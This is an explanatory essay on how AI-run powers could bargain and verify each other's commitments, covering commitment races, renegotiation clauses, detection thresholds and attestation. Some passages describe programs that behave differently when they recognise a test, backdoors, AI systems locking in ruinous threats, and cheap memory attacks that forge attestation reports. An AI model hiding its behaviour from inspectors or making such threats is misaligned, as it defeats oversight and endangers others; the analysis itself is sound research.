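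That result concerns the prisoner's dilemma, where the programs have only one cooperative outcome. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study games with several. In their example, two AI assistants try to agree on a meeting time, but the same payoffs fit two powers, A and B, choosing a voting rule. If both programs name the three-of-five rule, A gets 3 and B gets 1. If both name the four-of-five rule, A gets 1 and B gets 3. If both name unanimity, each gets 1. If they name different rules, there is no agreement and each gets 0.

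Suppose A believes that B's program will probably name four-of-five, but will switch to three-of-five if A's program names three-of-five no matter what. A's best choice is then a program that always names three-of-five. If B likewise expects A's program to switch, B submits a program that always names four-of-five, and both get 0. Each power chose the best program given its beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong. The two programs are not a program equilibrium, since either power would gain by switching, but powers that write their programs separately may not reach one.

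Powers dividing a resource can also commit to incompatible demands. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), gives the example of side A locking in a demand for 50% and side B locking in a demand for 70%. Suppose a fight would destroy 60% of the resource and leave each side with 20%. B could get 50% by asking for it. If B demands 70%, it gets 70% if A gives in and 20% if A fights, so the higher demand is better on average if B thinks A is more than 60% likely to give in. If B takes that gamble and A's program never accepts less than half, both end up with 20%. Better verification of the final programs would not help, because both commitments are genuine.

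The damage also depends on what the programs do when demands clash. One reader of *A high-level model of AI bargaining* proposed penalties that grow with the size of the disagreement. Each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share its own demand leaves over. It then destroys another half point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51%, each ends up with 47%, a small loss. But if A demands 50% and B demands 70%, the formula leaves A with 10% and B with 30%, so it destroys as much as the fight did.

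### What a power can do before it knows the other's program

DiGiovanni's model comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, and describes how AI systems might arrive at such a clash or avoid it. It divides bargaining into the phases before and after a time T, when both sides first know which single program the other has committed to. T depends on when the two sides choose their programs and finish checking each other's, not on a set deadline. After T, the programs report their demands and what they will do if those demands are incompatible.

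Before T, a power can make a partial commitment, which rules out some programs without choosing one. It might bind itself never to accept less than 50%, or hand its remaining decisions to a successor (a later system that takes over from it) whose published instructions require impartiality. This lets it influence the other side early and still have time to think about the details and develop better ways to commit.

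A power can also open or close an information channel, such as a server that both sides trust, through which it learns what the other has committed to. Closing the channel can protect a power that is not ready to commit. Suppose A wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that it is bound by that program. B could use the delay to lock in a high demand, which benefits B only if A learns of it and gives in. If A closes its channel, it shows B that such a demand would have no effect. But B can close its channel too, and then each may commit without knowing what the other has committed to.

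The model assumes that commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information, so it leaves out much of what powers would have to check. It also covers only two sides, so among five powers it would ignore any concern for what the other three think. It does not assume that the sides commit at the same moment or end up in equilibrium.

### The race to commit first

In the voting example, suppose A binds itself to the three-of-five rule and B learns of this before choosing its own program. B's best reply is to accept and get 1, so A gets 3. If B had bound itself first, the payoffs would be reversed. Each power gets 2 more by going first than by going second. Kokotajlo, in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), calls this a commitment race and argues that it pushes AI systems to bind themselves before they have thought enough. A power goes first only if the other learns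 of its commitment before making its own. If A commits in March and B commits in April without having heard of it, they can still clash.

Ignorance of the other side's commitments may be hard to avoid. In DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before finding out.

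The race can also trap systems that only want to protect themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose A and B divide 100 units of a resource, and A can use all of it but B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side two-thirds of what it could use, or about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A commits to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to about 117, and each sees the other as a bully.

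One objection is that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would foresee the danger of racing to commit. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early discourages the thinking that would reveal it. Another objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo answers that people can't bind themselves at will, whereas an AI might do so by changing its code, and that some AI systems may be too powerful for their victims to retaliate against. A power could try to remove the incentive to race by committing never to give in to anyone who commits first, but that commitment also works best if it is made first. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big. The argument depends on the slower side giving way, and no experiment yet shows how often powerful AI systems would do so.

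### Clauses for incompatible demands

One remedy is for each side to make its demand conditional, asking for 60% but withdrawing the demand if it finds that the other has locked in an incompatible one. This may fail, according to DiGiovanni's agenda, because if B can see that A will back down, B has a reason to demand more. A can see this too, so it may keep its demand unconditional.

A renegotiation clause avoids this problem because it leaves each power's demand unchanged. Each program contains a default, which is whatever it would have done without the clause, and a fallback. If the other program has no such clause, the default applies. If both have one and their defaults clash, they use the fallback if both propose the same one. In the voting example, A's program still demands three-of-five and B's four-of-five, but when these clash both fall back on unanimity, and each power gets 1 instead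 of 0.

The fallback can be unfair or even violent. In an example from the agenda, two systems negotiate over the values of a future AI. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. In their fallback, both try to seize control by force, but neither uses the device. This outcome is terrible, but both prefer it to the device being set off.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a power never expects to lose by adding a renegotiation clause, provided it is certain that the others won't punish it for having one. The powers might still propose different fallbacks, which would bring back the original problem, so each program can list a set of acceptable fallbacks, and the programs choose from the overlap. Under similar assumptions, each power is willing to make its set large enough to guarantee every power a minimum. That minimum is the worst payoff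 the power would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no power could do better without another doing worse. In the voting example, the minimum is 1 for each power, the same as under unanimity. The guarantee prevents the powers from ending up with no rule, but it doesn't decide between three-of-five and four-of-five.

The assumption about punishment may be too optimistic. According to the agenda, the published program offers its fallback to any counterpart with a renegotiation clause, however aggressive, so the counterpart has little to lose by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni thinks a conditional offer would fix this but has not yet confirmed it. Each power must also verify what the other's program would have demanded in a different situation, as well as what it demands in this one.

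### Reducing the cost of a clash without settling the dispute

A renegotiation clause is one kind of safe Pareto improvement. This is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, however they would have bargained. Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct one for a version of chicken. Applied to a dispute between two powers, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

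| | B insists | B gives way | B concedes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **A gives way** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

B would never concede everything, because giving way always pays it more. Yet conceding produces the largest total, 8, and the powers can use it if they can make payments to each other. They agree that each will write "insist" or "give way" on a piece of paper, and bind themselves to carry out a joint action and a payment that depend on what they wrote:

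| | B writes "insist" | B writes "give way" |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes "insist"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **A writes "give way"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

For example, if A writes "insist" and B writes "give way", B concedes everything and receives 3 from A, which leaves A with 5 and B with 3. If both write "insist", they hold a lottery. With probability 5/12 they suffer the original clash, and otherwise both give way, so each gets −2 on average.

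Every payoff in the second table is half the corresponding payoff in the first, plus 2.5. Rescaling a power's payoffs this way doesn't change which gambles it prefers, so each power has the same reasons to insist or give way. The two can therefore expect to do on paper whatever they would have done otherwise, and neither ends up worse off, so they don't have to agree on who would have won.

The example assumes that payments cost nothing to make and that a power would write down the same choice it would have made for real. It also leaves a 5/12 chance of disaster when both insist, which may be too high if the disaster is irreversible. Other versions avoid the disaster entirely. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe one in which two parties hold a lottery for a territory instead of fighting over it, with each party's odds equal to its chance of winning the war.

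A surrogate goal applies a similar idea to threats. A power designs its successor to dislike some harmless event, such as the destruction of a worthless object, and to give in to threats of that event about as readily as to threats of real damage. If the harmless event is slightly easier to carry out, a rival will prefer to threaten that. The rival can extract about as much as before, but if the threat fails and the rival carries it out, the power suffers no real loss.

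A safe Pareto improvement that makes conflict less harmful may tempt both sides to demand more. DiGiovanni's agenda suggests that a power should accept one only if accepting doesn't lead the other side to demand more. This condition may not be enough, because a power might demand 60% whether or not its rival accepts, but would have demanded only 50% had it known in advance that the rival would refuse.

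The powers must also choose among improvements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments made improvements much more common and more valuable, but it also tended to make agreeing on one harder, because the players could haggle over the payments.

### When secrets stand in the way

Fearon's other obstacle to a deal, private information, can remain even when a power could prove the truth about itself. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that offers its rival part of a disputed territory. The rival can accept or fight, and only the rival knows whether its army is strong or weak. It could let inspectors verify this, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could then attack.

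Suppose a strong country 2 would win a war 70% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time. The whole territory is worth 1, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. If country 1 thinks there is a 60% chance that country 2 is strong, it does best to offer 0.2, which only a weak country 2 would accept. A strong country 2 fights, with an expected payoff of 0.6. If it let the inspectors in, country 1 would raise its offer to 0.6 but would also attack the weak point, leaving country 2 worse off than in the war. Without the weak point, a strong country 2 would prove its strength and country 1 would take a refusal as a sign of weakness, so country 1 would learn which type it faced.

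Under conditional disclosure, a program reveals private information only to programs that have committed to using it in an agreed way. Country 2's program could reveal everything if country 1's program has committed to leaving the weak point alone and offering country 2 a share equal to its chance of winning. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and a weak one gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. Country 1 gets 0.46 on average instead of 0.44.

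DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such programs. The programs can sustain any feasible outcome, including efficient ones, that gives each player at least what it could expect if the others joined forces to punish it. If players could not prove their private information, they could reach only outcomes in which nobody gains by lying. The deal above is not such an outcome, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong and collect 0.7.

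The theorem assumes that a player may stay silent but can't present false information. Inspectors might be able to verify the size of an army, but the aims of an AI system would be much harder to check. An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), notes that an AI may have to share all its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to prove a single fact about itself. Country 2 would not need the condition if it could prove its strength without exposing its weak point, so it matters a great deal whether powers can prove compliance without revealing other secrets. The program that the paper proposes also discloses unconditionally with a small probability, for the same reason that Oesterheld's simulating program sometimes keeps the rule without checking. A cheat would therefore occasionally learn a secret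 without giving anything in return, and the victim could not take it back.

### Making a deal before anyone knows who will be strongest

Powers may find it easier to agree while they are all uncertain about their future strength. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026) makes this case for a deal between the United States and China before AGI (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) transforms the balance of power. Suppose that without a deal one of them will end up with 10,000 units of resources and the other with 1, that each has an even chance of winning, and that each values every tenfold increase equally. The gamble is then worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each about 5,000.

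The gains from a deal shrink as the odds become lopsided. Forethought measures these gains as the resources left over after each side receives just enough to make the deal as good as the gamble for it. At even odds, 9,800 of the 10,000 units are left over. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, about 6,000 are left, and at 99% only 879 are. Both sides would accept an equal split as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance. A power with a 99% chance would demand at least 91% of the resources, and would be unlikely to accept an equal vote.

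Forethought shows that waiting reduces the gains on average, even though it might bring the odds closer together. If both sides already use all the available information, they can't expect the odds to move in any particular direction, and a move towards even odds increases the gains by less than an equal move away reduces them. The stronger side may still want to wait for a better share, but the weaker side can offer it enough of today's larger gains to make up for that.

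The calculation assumes that the two sides agree on the odds. If each believed it had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand at least 63% of the resources, and no split could satisfy both. With these payoffs, no agreement is possible once both put their own chances above about 92%. Early uncertainty therefore helps only if the powers recognise it, and a power that exaggerates its chances can prevent an early deal as easily as a late one.

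Forethought also warns that the powers would be making very important decisions before they understood what they were giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people quickly sold theirs for very little. It adds that a power that later became sure of winning would have a strong reason to break the deal, so an early agreement needs enforcement that nobody has yet tested. Forethought is still more hopeful than not that great powers could enforce such a deal. It considers resource-sharing deals between them the most promising kind of early agreement, though the hardest to achieve.

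One compromise is to agree on a rule for a limited period, such as 20 years, and then renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But a fixed end date gives each power a reason to build up its strength before the new talks, and the new terms would reflect any resulting imbalance.

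An early deal and an early move in a commitment race both bind a power before it knows much. But the parties to a deal accept the same terms, and none has to be bound until the others are, while a power in a race chooses its own terms without knowing the others'. The danger is that a power will lock in its demands before talks begin. A useful first agreement might therefore be a promise by all five powers not to bind themselves to any threshold or voting weights until they have negotiated them together, though they would need to be able to verify that promise too.

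## What must be verified, and how certain the verifier must be

Suppose the five powers have agreed on a rule, and A wants to know whether B is bound by it. In the language of computer security, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies to treaties, B is the prover, the party whose compliance is in question, and A is the verifier, the party doing the checking. The statement "B is bound" combines four claims:

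1. The program that B has shown A is the one that makes B's decisions.
2. That program follows the shared rule on every input that matters.
3. Nothing else in B can take the step, whether another program, a military unit or a single official.
4. All of this will stay true.

B's promise depends on four claims. B can break it by making any one of them false, and it will choose the one that A checks least well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes the same point about rules for large AI projects, which it also splits into four parts. Suppose A would catch a swapped program 99% of the time, hidden misbehaviour in the program 95% of the time and a secret launch team 20% of the time. A careful cheat would use the secret launch team and face a 20% risk of being caught, which better program checks would not raise. The main exception is a cheat who combines several violations, each too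 small to notice.

### Why reading the program is not enough

A can read B's program, test it and perhaps prove things about it. The program's surroundings are much harder to examine. A has to judge from its general knowledge of B whether B's forces obey the program, whether B has a second laboratory, and whether the program's instructions mean what they seem to mean. A might prove that B's program never orders the release of an engineered organism without three approvals, but the proof is useless if B's officials record the release as a field trial.

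B can also change its surroundings before the inspection. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers an AI system that rebuilds itself so that others can read it, but first secretly changes something in its environment. For example, B could pay a contractor to release the organism in a year, delete all record of the order, and then open its program to A. A would see B's real program and find no trace of the order, but the release would still happen. Requiring B to disclose everything relevant about its surroundings would be impossibly strict, because even tiny differences in what two agents know can matter.

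A will therefore have to decide on partial evidence. *Precommitments* borrows the philosopher David Gauthier's word "translucent" for people whose cooperation others can predict better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

### When inspection changes nothing

Some partial evidence is useless, no matter how much of it there is. An undetectable deviation is a change in what a program does that doesn't affect anything the other side can observe. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both sides always have such deviations available, the possible outcomes are the same as if nobody had inspected anything.

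In their model, A's program receives a signal about B's program instead of its full text. Write τ(π) for the signal that A receives when B submits program π. B has undetectable deviations if, for every program π it might submit, every signal μ it might receive about A, and every action x, there is some program ρ such that:

- τ(ρ) = τ(π), so A cannot tell ρ from π, and
- ρ takes action x when it receives μ.

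The theorem concerns program equilibria in which neither player randomises. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of these equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game, which are the pairs of actions where neither player gains by changing only its own action. The payoff table has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both powers act alone.

The proof is short:

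1. Take any program equilibrium, and suppose that A's program takes action *a* and B's takes action *b*. Let x be B's best action against *a*.
2. B has a program ρ that looks the same to A as its current program but takes action x.
3. If B switches to ρ, A's program receives the same signal as before and still takes action *a*. B now gets the payoff of x against *a*.
4. B can't gain by switching, because the programs are in equilibrium. So *b* must already be as good for B as x.
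5. The same argument applies to A. Each action is therefore a best reply to the other, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium.

Every Nash equilibrium of the original game is also a program equilibrium, because each player can submit a program that ignores its signal and always takes the equilibrium action.

With the payoffs in the table, the agreement fails if even one power can deviate undetectably. If B can, the first four steps show that B acts alone in every equilibrium, and A's best reply is to act alone too.

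The theorem applies to much more than software, because Duclaux and colleagues use "program" for any device that commits a player, including a company's bylaws or a country's constitution. If B can hand its launch codes to a general without A noticing, B can deviate undetected even though A has read every line of B's software.

Testing a program without looking inside it has the same weakness. If A sees only how B's program responds to a set of test inputs, B can change the program's behaviour on all other inputs. Tests can deter B only if its program can't distinguish a test from the real decision. Backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only on inputs their maker can recognise or produce, are a real example of such deviation.

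### How much transparency is enough

Duclaux and colleagues found a sharp jump between no information and full information. They used the payoffs in the table and the same eight programs from their full-transparency experiment, but gave each program only the probability of facing each of the eight. Each program worked out which of them it would keep the rule with, added up their probabilities, and kept the rule if the total reached a level α, which they call caution. At α = 0.8, for example, DupocBot keeps the rule if it calculates at least an 80% chance that its opponent provably keeps the rule with it. DupocBot can now lose, because its actual opponent may be one of the other programs.

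They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty that the signal removes. Eight equally likely programs represent three bits of uncertainty. If H bits remain on average after the signal, transparency is t = 1 − H/3. At t = 0 the signal reveals nothing, and at t = 1 it identifies the program exactly. One kind of signal gave more probability to programs that behaved like the real opponent, and the other to programs with similar code. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

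| Caution α | Signal based on behaviour | Signal based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a caution of 0.8 and a transparency of 0.47, with signals based on behaviour, both sides act alone in every equilibrium. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appears, and every simulated population ended up in it. About 1.56 bits of uncertainty remain at that point, roughly as much as if the opponent were one of three equally likely programs. Powers that gradually improve their verification might therefore see no benefit for a long time and then a very large one. Even above the threshold, acting alone remains an equilibrium for two powers that expect it of each other.

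A program with a caution of 1 keeps the rule only if it is certain that its opponent is not the program that always acts alone. That certainty requires full transparency, because any weaker signal leaves at least a small probability of facing that program. Powers that insisted on certainty would also need full transparency to cooperate.

The exact thresholds mean little outside this experiment because they depend on the choice of eight programs and on the unsolved question about proof lengths. If that question has the opposite answer, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. The signals were also honest summaries of the programs. A real prover could design its program to produce a reassuring signal, which would make any given level of transparency less useful.

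What a signal reveals may matter more than how much it reveals. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), each program sees a single number that measures how differently the two programs make the present decision. Suppose each power submits a threshold, keeps the rule if the number it sees is no higher than that threshold, and otherwise acts alone. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus uniform random noise between 0 and 1. If both choose a threshold of 1, both always keep the rule. If B lowers its threshold to 0.9, the gap is 0.1, so B acts alone 20% of the time and A acts alone 10% of the time. With the payoffs in the table, B gains 1 each time it acts alone and loses 3 each time A does. On average B gains 0.2 and loses 0.3, so it is better off leaving its threshold at 1.

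One noisy number is enough here because B can't change its behaviour without changing the number. With a suitable measure of difference, such a number can support every cooperative outcome that full transparency can. But the powers would need a trustworthy source for it, and a number that compared only their code would not reveal B's contractor.

A power that is firmly bound but can't show it may gain nothing from it. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studies borrowers who offer investors an interest rate and may later refuse to pay. If they refuse, a court seizes their assets. By Li's formula, a borrower with assets of 0.24 can credibly promise 20% interest, and one with assets of 0.75 can promise 50%. If investors can't see the assets, both borrowers offer 20%, however rare the poorer type is. Only disclosure that rules out the worst case helps. The result depends on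 an assumption about how investors interpret unexpected offers, and powers negotiating a treaty may reason differently. But it suggests that A should look for evidence against the most dangerous possibility, such as a second launch system, before gathering more evidence that B is probably sincere.

### The chance of detection that deters cheating

How good the checks must be depends on what each side can gain or lose. The four payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma have the standard labels T, R, P and S. In the table, a power gets T = 3 if it acts alone while the other keeps the rule, R = 2 if both keep it, P = 0 if both act alone, and S = −1 if it keeps the rule while the other acts alone.

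Suppose A will keep the rule unless it catches B preparing to act alone, and let q be the probability that it does so in time. If A catches B, both act alone and B gets P. Otherwise B gets T. On average, cheating brings B qP + (1 − q)T, and honesty brings it R. B has no reason to cheat if

q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs in the table, q must be at least 1/3. Acting alone might bring B 200 instead of 3 if it let B dominate the others permanently, and q would then have to be at least 198/200, or 0.99.

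Capraro and Halpern (2016) reach the same condition in *Translucent Players*, which tries to explain why people cooperate in laboratory games that they play only once. They suggest that people expect others to sense when they are about to cheat. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. If a player thinks the other would detect a betrayal with probability α and would otherwise cooperate with probability β, cooperating is better when αβb > c. The payoffs in the table correspond to b = 3 and c = 1, so if β = 1, α must be above 1/3. If B thinks there is only an 80% chance that A will keep the rule, α must be above about 0.42.

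Several verifiers can reach the threshold together. If each of the other four powers has an independent 10% chance of noticing B's preparations, and any of them would warn the rest, the chance that B is detected is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. That just meets the threshold for the payoffs in the table, but falls far short if acting alone is worth 200.

The powers can also lower the threshold by making a successful betrayal less valuable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the most stable agreement on AI development is the one under which defecting first least improves a state's chance of winning the race. If the powers could cut the value of acting alone from 200 to 20, the required chance of detection would fall from 99% to 90%.

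A should aim above the threshold. At exactly 1/3, B is indifferent between honesty and cheating, so it would cheat if it slightly overestimated its chance of escape. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) proves a similar point about games in which one player commits first and the other responds after observing the commitment imperfectly. In most such games where the players' interests are not directly opposed, even a tiny uncertainty undermines the ideal commitment, and the first player should choose one slightly different from it. A cheat who faces a one-in-three chance of detection still succeeds two times out of three, so deterrence protects A only if B understands the odds and cares about the payoffs.

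### Catching a cheat in time

Detection helps only if A can still respond, and the time available to respond may shrink as an agreement goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between a leading country and one that is six months behind. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. But both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project started 24 months in would need only 5.74 months.

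Suppose inspectors visit once a month, and each visit has the same independent chance of exposing a project. Catching 99% of projects within 12 visits requires a 32% chance per visit. Catching 99% within six visits requires a 54% chance.

In Gan's example, monitoring starts to cost more than the countries gain from the agreement 18.9 months into the pause, when the time to catch up has fallen to 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement viable until month 31.8, while doubling it would make the agreement unviable from the start. These dates come from assumed payoffs and growth rates, so the pattern is more informative than the numbers. A standard of detection that is good enough when the powers sign may be too low two years later. For some irreversible steps, such as a first strike, there may be only minutes to respond even when the agreement begins.

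### The confidence that makes trust worthwhile

A also has to decide whether to rely on B at all. Let c be the probability that B is really bound. If A keeps the rule, it gets R if B is bound and S if B isn't, or cR + (1 − c)S on average. If A refuses to commit itself, B's conditional commitment lapses, both act alone and A gets P. Keeping the rule is at least as good for A if

c ≥ (P − S)/(R − S).

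With the payoffs in the table, this is also 1/3. If A would lose 98 from a betrayal instead of 1, it is 0.98.

The chance of detection depends only on A's checks, while the probability that B is bound also depends on what A believed before checking. Suppose A is at first 80% confident that B is bound, and A's checks catch a cheat 90% of the time and never accuse an honest power. If B passes, A's confidence rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or 97.6%, which is slightly too low if A would lose 98 if betrayed. If the checks catch a cheat only a third of the time, A's confidence rises to 86%. Checks good enough to deter a cheat with modest ambitions may therefore be far too weak to justify relying on a power whose ambitions A doesn't know.

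The standard rises further because B is bound only if all four claims are true. If the claims are independent, 98% confidence in B requires about 99.5% confidence in each. A must also rely on the three other powers, and a betrayal by any of them could do as much harm. To be 98% confident in all four powers, A would need about 99.9% confidence in each of sixteen claims. Independence is a rough assumption, since a power that lies about one claim is more likely to lie about another, but the calculation shows how quickly the confidence required in each claim rises with the number of claims.

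### False alarms

So far, we have assumed that the checks never accuse an honest power. Suppose instead that A runs 500 independent checks on B every year, and each has a 0.1% chance of falsely accusing B. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. To reduce that to 1%, A would have to cut the false-alarm rate of each check to about one in 50,000.

Most alarms would be false. If B has a 1% chance of cheating in a given year and the checks would certainly catch it, a false alarm that year is about 40 times as likely as a real violation. A could ignore small discrepancies, but B could then hide small violations among them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that methods based on random sampling may struggle to tell minor violations from statistical noise. Partly for this reason, it covers only large-scale uses of computing power, but an irreversible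 step may require less computing power than that.

A verifier can also trust too much. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) summarises a 1995 result by the economist Bagwell about two firms that choose how much to produce. The first firm normally gains by committing to a high output, because the second then produces less. Bagwell assumed that the second firm sees the first's choice with some error, and that any choice could produce any signal. If neither firm randomises, the advantage of going first disappears, however small the error. The second firm already knows what the first will do in equilibrium, so it blames any surprising signal on error, and the first firm's actual choice doesn't influence it. Similarly, if A were certain that B was honest, it would dismiss every failed check, and B could cheat freely.

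Other economists have disputed how much this matters. Van Damme and Hurkens replied that Bagwell relies too heavily on equilibria in which players don't randomise, according to *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring* (2023). *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* also finds conditions under which the first firm keeps its advantage. The powers can also avoid the problem by having A write its response to a failed check into its program in advance. A then can't explain the failure away, but it will respond to false alarms too.

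### What to do when a check fails

Studies of verification often leave others to decide how to respond to a violation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, covers detection but does not specify what should follow it. The International Atomic Energy Agency likewise checks nuclear compliance but mainly refers apparent violations to states, usually through the UN Security Council. Five powers that are each other's only enforcers would have to decide on the response themselves, and their choice would determine how much harm a false alarm does.

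The simplest response is to end the agreement after any failed check. With a 39% chance of a false alarm each year, the agreement would have less than a 1% chance of lasting ten years. This policy also weakens deterrence. Suppose the payoffs in the table cover one year, and a false alarm leads both powers to act alone. B's expected payoff from honesty then falls from 2 to about 1.2, because a false alarm may end the agreement even if B is honest. To deter B from cheating, the chance of stopping it would have to be about 60% instead of 33%.

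Under a graduated response, A repeats a failed check by a different method before it does anything drastic. If the second method also has a 0.1% error rate and its errors are independent of the first, the yearly chance of a double false alarm is only about 0.05%. But both methods must now catch a real violation for A to confirm it. If each catches 90% of violations, the two together confirm only 81%, which is too low when acting alone is worth 200. The second check also takes time, which B can use to finish its preparations. And if both methods rely on the same sensors or the same AI model, their errors are not independent, and one fault could set off both alarms.

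A can make delay less dangerous by taking reversible precautions at once. In Gan's model, a country that discovers a secret project restarts its own AI development. This response is believable because restarting recovers the country's position, and the country could stop again if the alarm proved false. The five powers could likewise agree that a failed check immediately suspends B's vote, opens the suspected site to inspectors and puts the other powers on alert. These measures would deter B only if they could still prevent it from completing the step or reduce what it gains.

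Automatic retaliation is the fastest response. It can also deter B when detection is poor, because it can leave B much worse off than if both powers acted alone. If acting alone is worth 200 and retaliation would leave B with −200, the required chance of detection falls from 99% to 49.5%. But a false alarm would trigger the same punishment. If the payoffs again cover one year, an honest B facing retaliation on that scale would be better off outside the agreement unless the yearly chance of a false alarm was below about 1%. If that chance was 39%, B would lose about 78 on average by taking part.

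According to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, the Soviet Union presumably built nuclear controls during the Cold War that sensor readings alone could trigger. Such a device is attractive because it is simple enough for outsiders to understand, but the Soviet government hardly mentioned its system to them, which defeated much of the purpose. Simple devices also adapt badly to events their designers didn't foresee, and nuclear deterrence has produced mistaken near-launches, some because of unusual weather. These devices suit destructive threats better than complicated agreements, since a sensor can detect an explosion but can't determine whether three of five powers gave valid approval. The powers could still automate reversible precautions, where a mistake would set them back days, and require a second, independent confirmation before any action they couldn't undo.

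## Checking that the program shown is the program that runs

The first of the four claims A must check about B is that the program B has shown is the one that makes B's decisions. The methods for checking this differ in what A has to trust. With a published hash, A still has to trust B about which program runs. With attestation, A trusts the maker of a chip, and with replay, A trusts the computers that repeat the computation. With a zero-knowledge proof, A relies almost entirely on mathematics.

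These methods can show that a particular program produced an output, but not that B acts on that output rather than on another system's advice. B's forces would therefore also have to refuse any order that arrives without evidence that the program produced it.

### Published hashes

A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from a file. Changing one bit of the file changes the whole fingerprint, and with a sound hash function nobody can find two files that share one. If B publishes the hash of its decision program, including the weights, inspectors can later check whether a file B hands them is the same one. Hashing takes very little time or hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a speed of 34 gigabits a second for one small hashing circuit, which would hash a terabyte of weights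 in about four minutes.

Cheating is just as easy, because a hash identifies a file, not the program a computer is running. B can publish the hash of an obedient program and run a different one. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how commercial services that promise private AI address the same problem. The provider publishes its source code and a fingerprint of the machine code built from it. The hardware signs a certificate identifying the code it is running, and auditors compare the certificate with the fingerprint. Public logs keep the certificates, so anyone can check later what ran on a given day. Both checks depend on the hardware's signature being trustworthy.

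### Attestation by secure chips

Attestation is signed evidence from a device about which software it is running. When the software starts, a protected part of the processor hashes it and stores the hash. To request a report, A sends B's processor a new random number. The processor signs the number and the stored hash with a key that never leaves the chip. A checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and the hash against the published one. The random number prevents B from reusing an old report.

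*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one widely used version, says the user still has to trust AMD, its firmware and the cryptographic algorithms. It also says the design does not protect against physical attacks. That is reasonable for a company renting computers in a cloud provider's guarded data centre, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better. But the guards at B's data centre work for B, so other powers can't rely on them to stop B from tampering with the machines.

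The physical attacks have become cheap. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes one, made public in 2025, whose equipment cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Server processors encrypt what they write to memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. The attackers put a small board between a memory module and its slot, recorded the encrypted traffic while the processor signed a report, and worked out the signing key from the repetitions. With the key, they could sign a report for any software on any machine. They also ran unprotected AI workloads while passing Nvidia's attestation. Intel told them that an update could not fix the encryption in existing processors.

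*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents a cheaper device, a board made from $159 of parts that makes chosen writes to memory disappear. The board introduces an error that makes the memory module discard the write command, then blocks the alert that would normally reach the processor. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly. On Intel's system, the researchers started a machine running software of their choice and overwrote its recorded hash with that of a legitimate program. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false hash. The attack needs brief physical access, which the paper says attackers could get through insiders, tampering during delivery or government compulsion, and a power cheating on its own agreement would have all three available.

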